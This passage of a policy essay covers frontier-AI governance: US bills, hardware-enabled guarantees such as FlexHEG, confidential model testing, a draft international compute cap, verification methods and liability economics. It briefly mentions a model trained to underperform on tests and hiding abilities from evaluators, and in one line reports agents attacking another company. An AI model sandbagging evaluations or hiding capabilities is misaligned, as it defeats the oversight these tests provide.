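The government adopted a voluntary alternative first. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is not legally binding, so it gives officials no new power to halt a model and sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor. The administration and companies have also discussed how to carry out the voluntary cybersecurity reviews in Trump's June executive order.

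Neither House bill had left committee. The FRONTIER Act went to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by September. The Kill Switch Act was with the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. House Democrats then elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before the current session ends. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He accepts federal law overriding weaker state laws, but not stronger ones.

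Trahan has moved towards the same position. Her outline, released on 19 November, would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal rules do, but Broadband Breakfast had seen no bill text a week later. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If he withdraws, Democrats could still pass the bill in the House, but they would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI development, would still have to sign it. If he vetoed it, an override would need 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

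## Chips designed to enforce rules themselves

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act would work only if the developer obeyed or a court forced it to. Some engineers want to build such rules into the hardware, so that a chip would stop working on a prohibited job whatever its owner wanted. The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* for ARIA, a British government research agency. It combines compute governance with an evaluation mandate and a deployment limit, using hardware both to produce the evidence and to enforce the rules.

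### The processor, the enclosure and the signed rules

FlexHEG adds two parts to an AI chip. A small "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and the rest of the data centre, where it can inspect the instructions and data that go in and out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both to protect them from an owner who might open them to get around the rules. One enclosure could hold several chips that share a guarantee processor.

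How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the chips have to do. If they only have to produce trustworthy records, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, because it shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. If they must also block forbidden work, it is not enough, because the owner could open it and train the model before an inspector arrived. For this case, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes an enclosure that detects the intrusion and permanently disables the chip.

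The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. The processor accepts a new version only if the right parties have signed it cryptographically. The signers could be the chip's owner alone, a regulator, or a group of governments, such as any five out of seven. The processor could also require an update every three months and block the chip if the owner doesn't install it. Regulators could then fix security flaws or change a threshold without replacing any chips, but whoever signs the updates could also shut the chips down by withholding updates.

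To limit that power, a chip whose rules have expired could fall back on a permanent minimum set, such as a cap on the number of linked chips. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights for chip owners. But if the minimum set contains a loophole, nobody can reliably make owners install a corrected version.

In David Dalrymple's original concept, chips would have checked every rule themselves and sent the authorities no information, not even the chips' location. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions probably can't achieve this. Many safety rules are too vague for a chip to check, and it would take years of use to justify trusting the hardware without inspections.

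### One training run under the rules

Suppose Calder, the invented developer from earlier sections, uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model on 100,000 chips as fast as the H100, each with a guarantee processor. At 30% of peak speed, the run takes about 78 days. The rules require a test for dangerous capabilities after every 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly every 19 days.

Before the run, Calder submits a map of the cluster that identifies every chip and its links. Each guarantee processor requests permission from an outside authority to send data to the chips it is linked to. If the authority agrees, it supplies those chips' public keys, which the processors use to set up encrypted connections. A chip that isn't on the map can't read the traffic. The authority now has an attestation, a statement of the cluster's size signed by the devices themselves, and it could have refused to approve more than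 a certain number of them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between H100s would take about 3% of the chips' computing power.

During the run, each guarantee processor counts its chip's operations and attaches a signed receipt to every result the chip passes on. Adding up the receipts would overstate the total. If one chip uses 10 units of computation to produce a result and sends it to two others, which use 5 units each, the two final receipts show 15 units apiece. They add up to 30, but the chips performed only 20, so the receipts must record where each operation took place to avoid counting the first 10 twice. At the end, Calder can give a regulator one signed statement that the model took less than 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or its training methods.

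Receipts could also show that a run did not happen. In 30 days, Calder's chips can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^26 operations on 16-bit numbers. If receipts for work and idle time account for all of that capacity, Calder can't have used those chips for a secret run. The receipts don't cover chips outside the system. Computation done elsewhere could also enter a run disguised as training data, which Petrie and colleagues regard as an open but probably solvable problem.

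When the count reaches 5 × 10^25, the guarantee processors block further training until they receive a signed result from the required test. Training resumes if the score is below the danger threshold, but if it is above, the rules could end the run or require Calder to apply for a licence to continue.

The finished weights leave the chips only in encrypted form, and only approved chips can decrypt them. Those chips run the model only with its safeguards switched on. A foreign government could then use Calder's model privately in its own data centre without being able to copy it or remove the safeguards. But the chips can't detect a user's purpose. For example, a search for software flaws involves the same computation whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

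Parts of every step exist, mostly in products made for other purposes:

| Step | Existing technology | Still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Signed rules | Chips that start only with firmware signed by their maker | Rules that several governments must sign |
| Cluster size | Software that maps a cluster for its operator | A map that the operator can't falsify |
| Metering | Counters on the chip, which the operator can reset | Protected meters, and receipts that follow a model across thousands of chips |
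| Evaluation | A prototype of a private test on existing secure hardware | Training that stops until the model has taken the test |
| Deployment | Encrypted processing on a single chip | Weights that run only on approved chips with safeguards on |

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) reported that a team was building a demonstration unit from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000. The unit was a starting point for other researchers and was not meant to meet all the security requirements. According to Ansari, nobody had manufactured the full design or tested it against physical attacks as of April 2026.

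### Tests that keep both the model and the questions secret

Developers don't want outsiders to copy their models, and testers don't want developers to see the questions, because a developer could train a model to give the desired answers. Secure hardware could protect both sides:

1. Calder and the tester agree on a program that will run the test and on what it may reveal, such as a single score.
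2. The hardware sends both of them a signed statement of the software it has loaded, and they check that it is the agreed program.
3. Calder sends its weights and the tester sends the questions, both encrypted so that only this hardware can read them.
4. The program runs the test, signs the score together with a hash of the weights, and deletes everything else.

Petrie and colleagues cite a prototype of such a test that OpenMined, a privacy-technology group, made using existing hardware. But in April 2025, the secure mode of Nvidia's chips did not yet support spreading a job over several chips, as the largest models require. Nvidia had suggested its next generation would.

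Suppose the program reports a score of 41%, below a danger threshold of 60%. If the hardware is sound, Calder can't have altered the score or substituted a weaker model, and anyone can later compare the hash with the model in use. But the result doesn't show that 60% is the right threshold or that the questions cover the abilities that matter. The same model might score 70% with better instructions and access to a web browser.

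Calder could also have trained the model to do badly on anything that resembles a test. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. Training records could perhaps show that no such training took place, but this is hard to prove without revealing how Calder trained the model.

Secrecy also makes a bad test harder to notice. Outside researchers can't criticise questions they haven't seen, and Calder can't point out a mistake in the answer key. A regulator could ask a second group of experts to review the test in confidence. The method works best for tests that a program can score. Specialists who probe a model for several days need to read its answers, which reveal something about the model.

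### Expiring licences, meters and attestation

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes simpler mechanisms. It draws on an August 2024 workshop with researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

One is an expiring licence, a signed file that lets the chip run at full speed for a set amount of computation. A meter counts down this allowance, and when it runs out, the chip stops or slows until the owner obtains another licence. The signature shows that the licence is genuine, a serial number prevents the owner from using it twice, and a device number ties it to one chip. In a RAND proposal that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its performance, so Calder's 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on its processors.

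The licence has to expire because the owner controls the chip's network connection and could block a stop signal. With an expiring licence, the authority can stop the chip by not sending a renewal. How quickly this works depends on the size of the allowance. A licence for 10^21 operations lasts one of Calder's chips about 39 days. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lasts at most 45 days, so Calder might keep training for most of that time. Daily licences would act faster, but the authority would have to issue 100,000 a day, and a fault in its system could stop lawful work everywhere. An expired licence also stops every job on the chip, not only work on the suspended model.

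Meters could also be used on their own to report a chip's activity to a regulator without stopping any computation. Modern AI chips already count operations, memory transfers and energy use, but their makers built these counters to find faults, and operators can reset them. Ansari suggests adapting the counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and reserving sealed processors for agreements between states.

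Attestation can also document how a developer trained a model. In 2025 the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on software that uses security features in existing chips to sign a record of the code and data in a training run. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be relatively quick to introduce. But it provides evidence without enforcing anything, because the developer can still run other software that produces no record.

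### Feasibility and development times

Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible" but expect early versions to compromise on security. O'Gara and colleagues are less enthusiastic about mechanisms that require major changes to chip designs, because these could take several years to reach production. They see more value in additions to chips already in use.

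Ansari classes FlexHEG and hardware off-switches, like built-in meters, as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. He considers attestation near-term if it builds on current commercial hardware, but says a version that could withstand a hostile state also requires research. He rates multi-party approval, in which a training run can start only after several parties have signed it, as speculative.

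The two published timetables are similar:

| | Development | Replacing older chips | Total | If work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |
| Estimate cited by Ansari | 1.5 to 4 years | 4 years | 5.5 to 8 years | Mid-2032 to early 2035 |

Aarne contributed to both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Petrie co-wrote both the FlexHEG reports and the paper by O'Gara and colleagues, so the same few people produced much of this literature.

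The schedule matters because governments can impose a new chip design only while a few companies make the best chips. Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode by about 2032 at the pessimistic end and 2036 at the optimistic end. In either case, the slower end of the development range would leave little or no time to spare. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG in large-scale use by 2027, but even their fastest estimate for built-in hardware, counted from their April 2025 report, runs to the end of 2028. Only a simpler version using firmware or added parts could come close to their target.

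### Security and concentrated power

A chip's owner can keep it in a private building for years and try to defeat its protections. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably get through the best enclosures available, although they can't estimate what this would cost per chip. Ansari replies that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and leaves evidence if a government cheats. This is a good reply for training, where a developer would have to compromise thousands of chips unless one flaw worked on all of them. It is weaker for deployment, because one compromised server might be enough to leak a model's weights.

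The political objection is that whoever signs the rules or licences could use them against a rival company or another country. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed so that government agencies could listen to encrypted calls. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses prevented its wide adoption. Nvidia and China have already objected to the idea of a kill switch in exported chips, and FlexHEG's stricter versions are designed partly to be able to stop a chip.

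As safeguards, supporters of these mechanisms propose making the design open for anyone to inspect, applying the rules only to large AI systems, and requiring several governments to approve each change. The approval requirement would restrain one abusive government, but a hostile signatory could also use it to delay an urgent security fix. Petrie and colleagues concede that those with the power to set rules might not agree to limit themselves. Their safest alternative is chips that only produce records, which would give governments no new means of coercion. Governments would then have to enforce their rules through courts and penalties, as they do now.

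### Cost, old chips and other manufacturers

Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guess, that developers would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary use, 5% if a regulation required it, and 20% with high-level support. For Calder's roughly $1.05 billion run, 5% is about $52 million. These figures are design targets, not prices.

Repairs and false alarms could add more. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and technicians can't open a sealed enclosure to replace one. If each enclosure held one chip and averaged one false alarm every thousand years, Calder would have about 21 false alarms during its 78-day run. If an alarm permanently disabled the chip, each false alarm would destroy a working chip. The enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Existing enclosures protect small security devices that produce far less.

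Chips already in use have no guarantee processor, and manufacturers sell more of them every month. Petrie and Aarne reply that new chips displace old ones from frontier training within about four years, but old chips can still train smaller models. Rather than wait for new chips, data centres could replace the network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the cluster, with one that contains a guarantee processor. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security barrier between customers. However, an owner can bypass an added part more easily than a built-in one, so the card would need a strong enclosure around it.

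The network card could also help with chips from other makers. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are designing their own chips, and a mechanism built around Nvidia's products might not fit them. A card that inspects only the data going in and out doesn't need to know how the chip works inside. Someone would still have to make every manufacturer and data centre install the card, and a country that produces its own chips could refuse, so universal adoption would require treaties.

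### The same records in an insurer's hands

An insurer could use these records to check whether a developer had complied with its policy. Suppose an insurer covers Calder's model on condition that the tested version runs only with its filters on. After an attack, signed deployment records could show whether the filters were running. Neither Petrie and colleagues nor Ansari discusses insurers. They have regulators, auditors and other states in mind, so I have inferred the value to an insurer from what the records would contain.

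The records would be less useful for setting a premium. Privacy-preserving certificates reveal as little as possible, so an insurer told only that a model scored below 60% couldn't tell whether it scored 10% or 59%. The insurer would want the actual scores and details of the test, which the developer and the tester have reasons to withhold. It would also need to know how scores relate to losses, which a certificate can't show. Calder could agree to disclose more in return for a lower premium, but the same records might later help a victim prove that Calder had been careless.

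Shared hardware would also expose an insurer to many claims at once. If the insurer covered ten developers that relied on the same guarantee processor, one design flaw could make all ten sets of records unreliable on the same day. The insurer would have to limit its total exposure to that design, however well each developer had scored.

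## International limits on training and how they would be verified

A country that makes its own chips could ignore every rule described so far, and a dangerous model trained there could harm people elsewhere. Some researchers therefore want governments to agree on a worldwide limit on training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a moratorium based partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much fuller, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It was released in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI.

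Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to keep superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, under control, and they would halt progress towards it for decades if necessary. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their case rests on argument, arms-control precedents and estimates of what chips can do. They describe the numbers in their draft agreement as best guesses and concede that governments aren't yet willing to sign anything like it.

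### The compute limits in the draft

| Training run | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | About a week's work for 16 H100s |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval and monitoring | GPT-3, at 3.15 × 10^23 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | EU threshold, at 10^25 |
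| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited | A tenth of the main cap |

The cap is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and Calder's run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would use 200 times as much compute as the cap allows. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Many of those models are public, so the draft lets people keep using them and restricts only further training. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models from the same amount of compute.

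A developer training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show its code and data to a new international technical body and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and give written approval before training started. The technical body could inspect the model during the run and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

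### Registering chips and restricting research

To enforce the cap, governments would need to know where the chips are. The draft requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be at a declared site open to inspectors. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of its clusters with their locations, chip types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them.

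Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because that many would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP at half their peak 8-bit speed. The draft also counts chips in different buildings as one cluster if they are networked to work together. An appendix suggests the 120-day deadline is too tight. In it, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find the clusters of over 10,000 chips on the first day and those of over 100 by day 100, but to need two years to find the smallest. A country could therefore miss the deadline without trying to cheat.

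Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to other countries would face a presumption of denial. This would give China a reason to join, because it would get easier access to American chips than it has under current export law.

The cap would become less effective over time if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. Governments could not fund, teach or publish this work. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

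Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. But they also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a small team can develop a new method on ordinary computers. The cap depends on the research ban, which would be harder to verify than the cap itself.

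### Inspections, sanctions and the use of force

Any member could request an inspection of a suspected site. If an executive council approved the request, the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. The council would decide by consensus and initially consist of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence agencies to make up for this, and it forbids members to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensing.

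If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. A member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence can also act on its own. As a last resort it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force, whether or not the target country has signed. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

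Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly strengthens deterrence and makes abuse less likely. But the promise not to retaliate would be hardest to keep just after one nuclear power had bombed another's data centre. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

### Pauses that depend on test results

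A conditional agreement would let developers train large models and require a pause only if tests revealed a danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that frontier models must be tested for how much they increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it and pass further tests before deploying the model widely. According to Ansari, Scholefield and colleagues have proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in which countries would verify each other's compliance.

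Calder could not start its run under the MIRI draft, whereas under a conditional agreement it could start and might never have to stop. The two approaches also have different hardware requirements. To enforce a cap, inspectors must determine how much computation took place, and a government can prevent violations by withholding chips. To enforce a conditional rule, inspectors must also confirm that Calder deploys the model it tested, and the decision to pause depends on the test.

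Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. As ANI reported them, none of the three steps is a limit on compute or requires new hardware. Evaluators inside Anthropic could examine its unreleased models, but they couldn't tell whether a company in another country was secretly training a larger one.

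### What each layer of verification can detect

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared chips do what their owner says and checking that there are no undeclared chips. They draw on existing research and 18 expert interviews to derive six largely independent layers of verification, each of which they think could eventually verify compliance by itself. Three use technology (security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors for measurements such as power use) and three use people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work). Sales records, satellite images and inspections can supplement them.

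| Method | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip registers | Chips that a buyer received but did not declare | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large undeclared data centres | Small sites, and the kind of work at any site |
| Inspections | Whether a suspected building contains AI chips | Sites that nobody suspects |
| Power sensors | More computing than the owner declared | The content of the computation |
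| Network taps | Data traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Chips without a tap, and tampering with the tap |
| On-chip reports | Amount of compute, cluster layout and location | Older chips, and chips with compromised security |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret sites and false declarations | Small, loyal teams |

The methods that rely on people are closest to ready because they need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The reports from chips that O'Gara and colleagues describe could be the most precise, but only if every government trusted the chips.

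### Undeclared sites

Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres of about 10,000 H100s from their size, heat and power lines. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that none has become a data centre. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether data centres of 1,000 chips could be found, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

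A site of 1,000 chips is large enough to break the agreement. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s would reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days and thirty times the cap in a year. They think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China, though they don't show how they arrived at that range. If even the low figure is right, sales records would leave enough chips unaccounted for to fill a hundred such sites.

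Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the same speed, 2,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Their methods therefore suit a cap near the EU or California thresholds better than a cap of 10^24, which those chips would reach in six days.

A developer could also rent chips in a country outside the agreement. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, warns that this would defeat checks based on tracking shipments or locating chips. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor chips in member countries regardless of who rented them. They couldn't monitor chips in countries that refuse to join, so the draft is meant to keep new chips out of those countries.

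### Training disguised as deployment

The operator of a declared site may claim to be answering customers' questions while training a new model. Software can often detect this. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against an operator that disguises its work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even tamper-proof power meters and bandwidth monitors can't show what a chip is computing.

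Inspectors could make it harder to disguise training as inference by connecting the chips with slow cables. Training as practised in 2025 needs much faster links than inference does, so chips connected this way could still serve customers but would train a large model very inefficiently. Researchers are working on training methods that need less communication between chips. These methods would weaken the safeguard, which is one reason the MIRI draft would ban research on them.

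Another approach is to check the operator's accounts:

1. The operator declares every job that its chips performed and keeps the code and data.
2. Inspectors rerun a random sample of the jobs on computers they trust and compare the results.
3. Sensors measure the power the site used, from which inspectors estimate how much computation took place.
4. If the declared jobs add up to less than the estimate, the operator has to explain the gap.

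The accounts would have to be very accurate for a low cap to be enforceable. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s at half their 8-bit peak speed can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. A forbidden run of 10^24 operations would use only 4% of that. At a site with 100,000 chips it would use 0.4%, and an estimate based on power readings might well be wrong by more than that. The smaller site could not reach a cap of 10^26 operations in a month even if it did nothing else.

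The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief reports that experts' estimates for hardware that could verify compliance between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Baker and colleagues are more hopeful but say that a state could probably get around the technical layers until much more research has been done. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. The brief and the two proposals are not fully independent, since Baker and Scher both took part in the discussion behind the brief.

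Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors permanently on site. If the inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. This rule would let the agreement begin before the technology was ready, but it could also stop a lot of lawful work.

### Arguments for and against a fixed cap

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but they chose to limit training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a test afterwards may come too late. By then the developer has the dangerous model, and a thief could copy it. The test may also miss abilities that the testers can't bring out or the model hides. A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about. They compare it to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at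 150 kilotons.

Such a cap would also stop developers from training harmless models. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could have sped up medical research, the world would lose that benefit without learning whether the model was dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that existing models would stay in use and that developers could still build specialised systems for medicine and other fields. This answers only part of the objection, because much of the value of recent AI comes from general-purpose models, and the halt could last for decades.

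How people weigh these drawbacks depends mainly on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and their answers were all opinions about something nobody can yet measure. A conditional agreement looks much more attractive to someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand and decades away.

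Critics also fear how governments would use the power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but consider the alternative worse, since whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence would have far more power than any inspector. This argument would persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon.

Concealment and smaller training runs are more practical problems. Scher and colleagues would address both by acting early, before chips spread further and algorithms improve. A fixed cap would last longer than they fear if small developers have gained as little from better algorithms as Gundlach and colleagues found. But the draft agreement leaves large clusters intact, so a government that openly broke it could move fast. With 100,000 H100s, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three hours and 10^26 in 12 days. Destroying the chips would give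 other countries years to respond, but Scher and colleagues rejected this because of the cost.

The cap also does little about models that already exist. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running the models of the time was unlikely to bring superintelligence much closer. But they warned that once a model can cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, an agreement must also control how people run it, which would require more intrusive monitoring. In 2026 the US government briefly blocked Claude Mythos 5 because of its hacking abilities, and OpenAI's agents attacked another company. A cap adopted now would not stop people from running Mythos 5 or the model behind those agents.

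### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China are talking about AI but have not announced negotiations on a cap. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and the Chinese government calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions compute limits or inspections.

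*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He was speaking on 10 November, before a further meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen. Such sharing is closer to a conditional agreement than to a cap, but it doesn't oblige either country to test a model or act on the result. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

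Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to their agreement, and the incident channel resembles an early step on it. At the same stage, the two countries would notify each other of very large training runs and exchange confidential information about data centres. These commitments would be modest compared with a cap and would give both sides practice in checking declarations.

### Liability between states

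None of the draft's fifteen articles makes a state liable for harm to another or requires insurance. The only payments it discusses are executive council members' contributions to the coalition's budget and compensation that governments could give owners who hand over their chips. Leaving out liability and insurance makes sense for human extinction, the draft's main concern, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. The omission is harder to justify for smaller harms, including those the agreement itself could cause.

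A member might act on faulty intelligence and bomb a data centre that was being used for weather forecasting. The council could find the attack unjustified and call for sanctions, but the draft gives the owner and the victims' families no claim to compensation. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could probably block even the finding. Other treaties do require compensation. For example, under the 1972 convention on liability in space, a state must pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not careless.

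## Economic models of safety rules combined with liability

Most of the laws and bills described so far set rules in advance, and few give victims a new way to claim damages. Economists have studied when safety rules work better than lawsuits and when a government should use both. The basic models date from the 1980s and concern accidents in general, but a more recent model deals with AI.

### What decides between regulation and liability

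The classic comparison of liability and safety regulation is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identifies four considerations for comparing the two. He did not discuss AI, so the last column of the table applies his reasoning to it.

| Consideration | Favours liability if | Favours regulation if | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
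| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more | The regulator knows more | Developers know their models better, but governments may know more about attackers |
| Ability to pay | The company's assets cover the harm | The harm could exceed them | The worst harms would exceed them |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who harmed them | The harm is hard to trace or thinly spread | Tracing a cyberattack to a model is difficult |
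| Cost of running the system | Accidents are rare, because courts act only after harm | Victims would have to bring many separate lawsuits | Depends on the type of harm |

If a man chops down a tree and it hits his neighbour's garage, liability works well. He knows the tree better than any official does, he can probably pay for the damage, and the neighbour knows whom to sue. With a nuclear accident or a drug that harms people years later, at least one of these conditions fails. AI developers know their systems better than regulators do, which favours liability. But at least for the largest harms, developers may be unable to pay and victims may not know whom to sue, which favours regulation.

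### A precaution worth $500 million

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns most of these considerations into mathematics. A company chooses how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. It cares only about average costs, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 as a cost of $1. Under liability alone, it minimises:

cost of care + chance of an accident × chance of a lawsuit × (the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

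Society's cost is the cost of care plus the chance of an accident times the full harm. The company's cost is lower if victims might not sue or if the company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it causes. In either case, the company spends too little on care.

Suppose a $200 million precaution would cut the chance that a model causes $100 billion of harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm falls by 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million, so the precaution is worth its cost. Whether the developer takes the precaution depends on how much the developer itself stands to lose. The table assumes that victims always sue and that an insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

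| Developer | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay $100 billion | $1 billion | $700 million | Takes it |
| Has $10 billion, uninsured | $100 million | $250 million | Declines |
| Has $10 billion and $50 billion of insurance, priced by risk | $600 million | $500 million | Takes it |
| Same insurance, but the insurer can't observe the precaution | $600 million | $750 million | Declines |

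The uninsured developer can lose at most $10 billion, so the precaution saves it only 0.5% of that, or $50 million. With insurance priced by risk, the precaution also cuts the premium from $500 million to $250 million. That saving alone exceeds the precaution's $200 million cost. The developer would still lose its own $10 billion in a disaster, because the harm is larger than the policy.

If the insurer can't tell whether the developer took the precaution, it charges $500 million either way, and the incentive disappears. For smaller accidents, such insurance would give the developer less reason to be careful than having no insurance. An uninsured developer would risk losing its own $10 billion in a $40 billion accident, but a $50 billion policy would pay the whole claim.

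The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, because it expects to lose $100 million without insurance, and its costs with insurance are at least $500 million. A law would have to require the cover.

### Where evaluations and hardware records could help

The insured developer saves $100 million if it takes the precaution and can prove it, so it would pay up to that amount for proof. If the precaution is a filter that blocks dangerous requests, an evaluation could measure how often attackers get past it. The signed deployment records described earlier could show that the developer did not later switch the filter off to save money. Neither would prove to the insurer that the chance of disaster had fallen from 1% to 0.5%, because that chance also depends on how many people try new attacks.

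Hardware records could also make lawsuits more likely to succeed. Suppose a developer can pay the full $100 billion, but victims have only a 30% chance of tracing the harm to its model. The precaution then saves the developer $150 million, which is less than it costs. If cloud providers' records raised the chance to 60%, the saving would be $300 million and the developer would take the precaution. The records would not change the decision of the uninsured developer with $10 billion, because the precaution saves it only $50 million even if a successful lawsuit is certain.

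Some harms are too large for liability and insurance to give developers enough reason to take precautions. If the possible harm were $10 trillion, the precaution would save society an expected $50 billion, but the insured developer would still save only $300 million. If the precaution's cost rose to $1 billion, the developer would refuse it, even though society would gain fifty times that amount. If no insurer could offer much more cover, the government would have to require the precaution or forbid the activity, for example by banning release or capping compute.

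### Why Shavell would often use both

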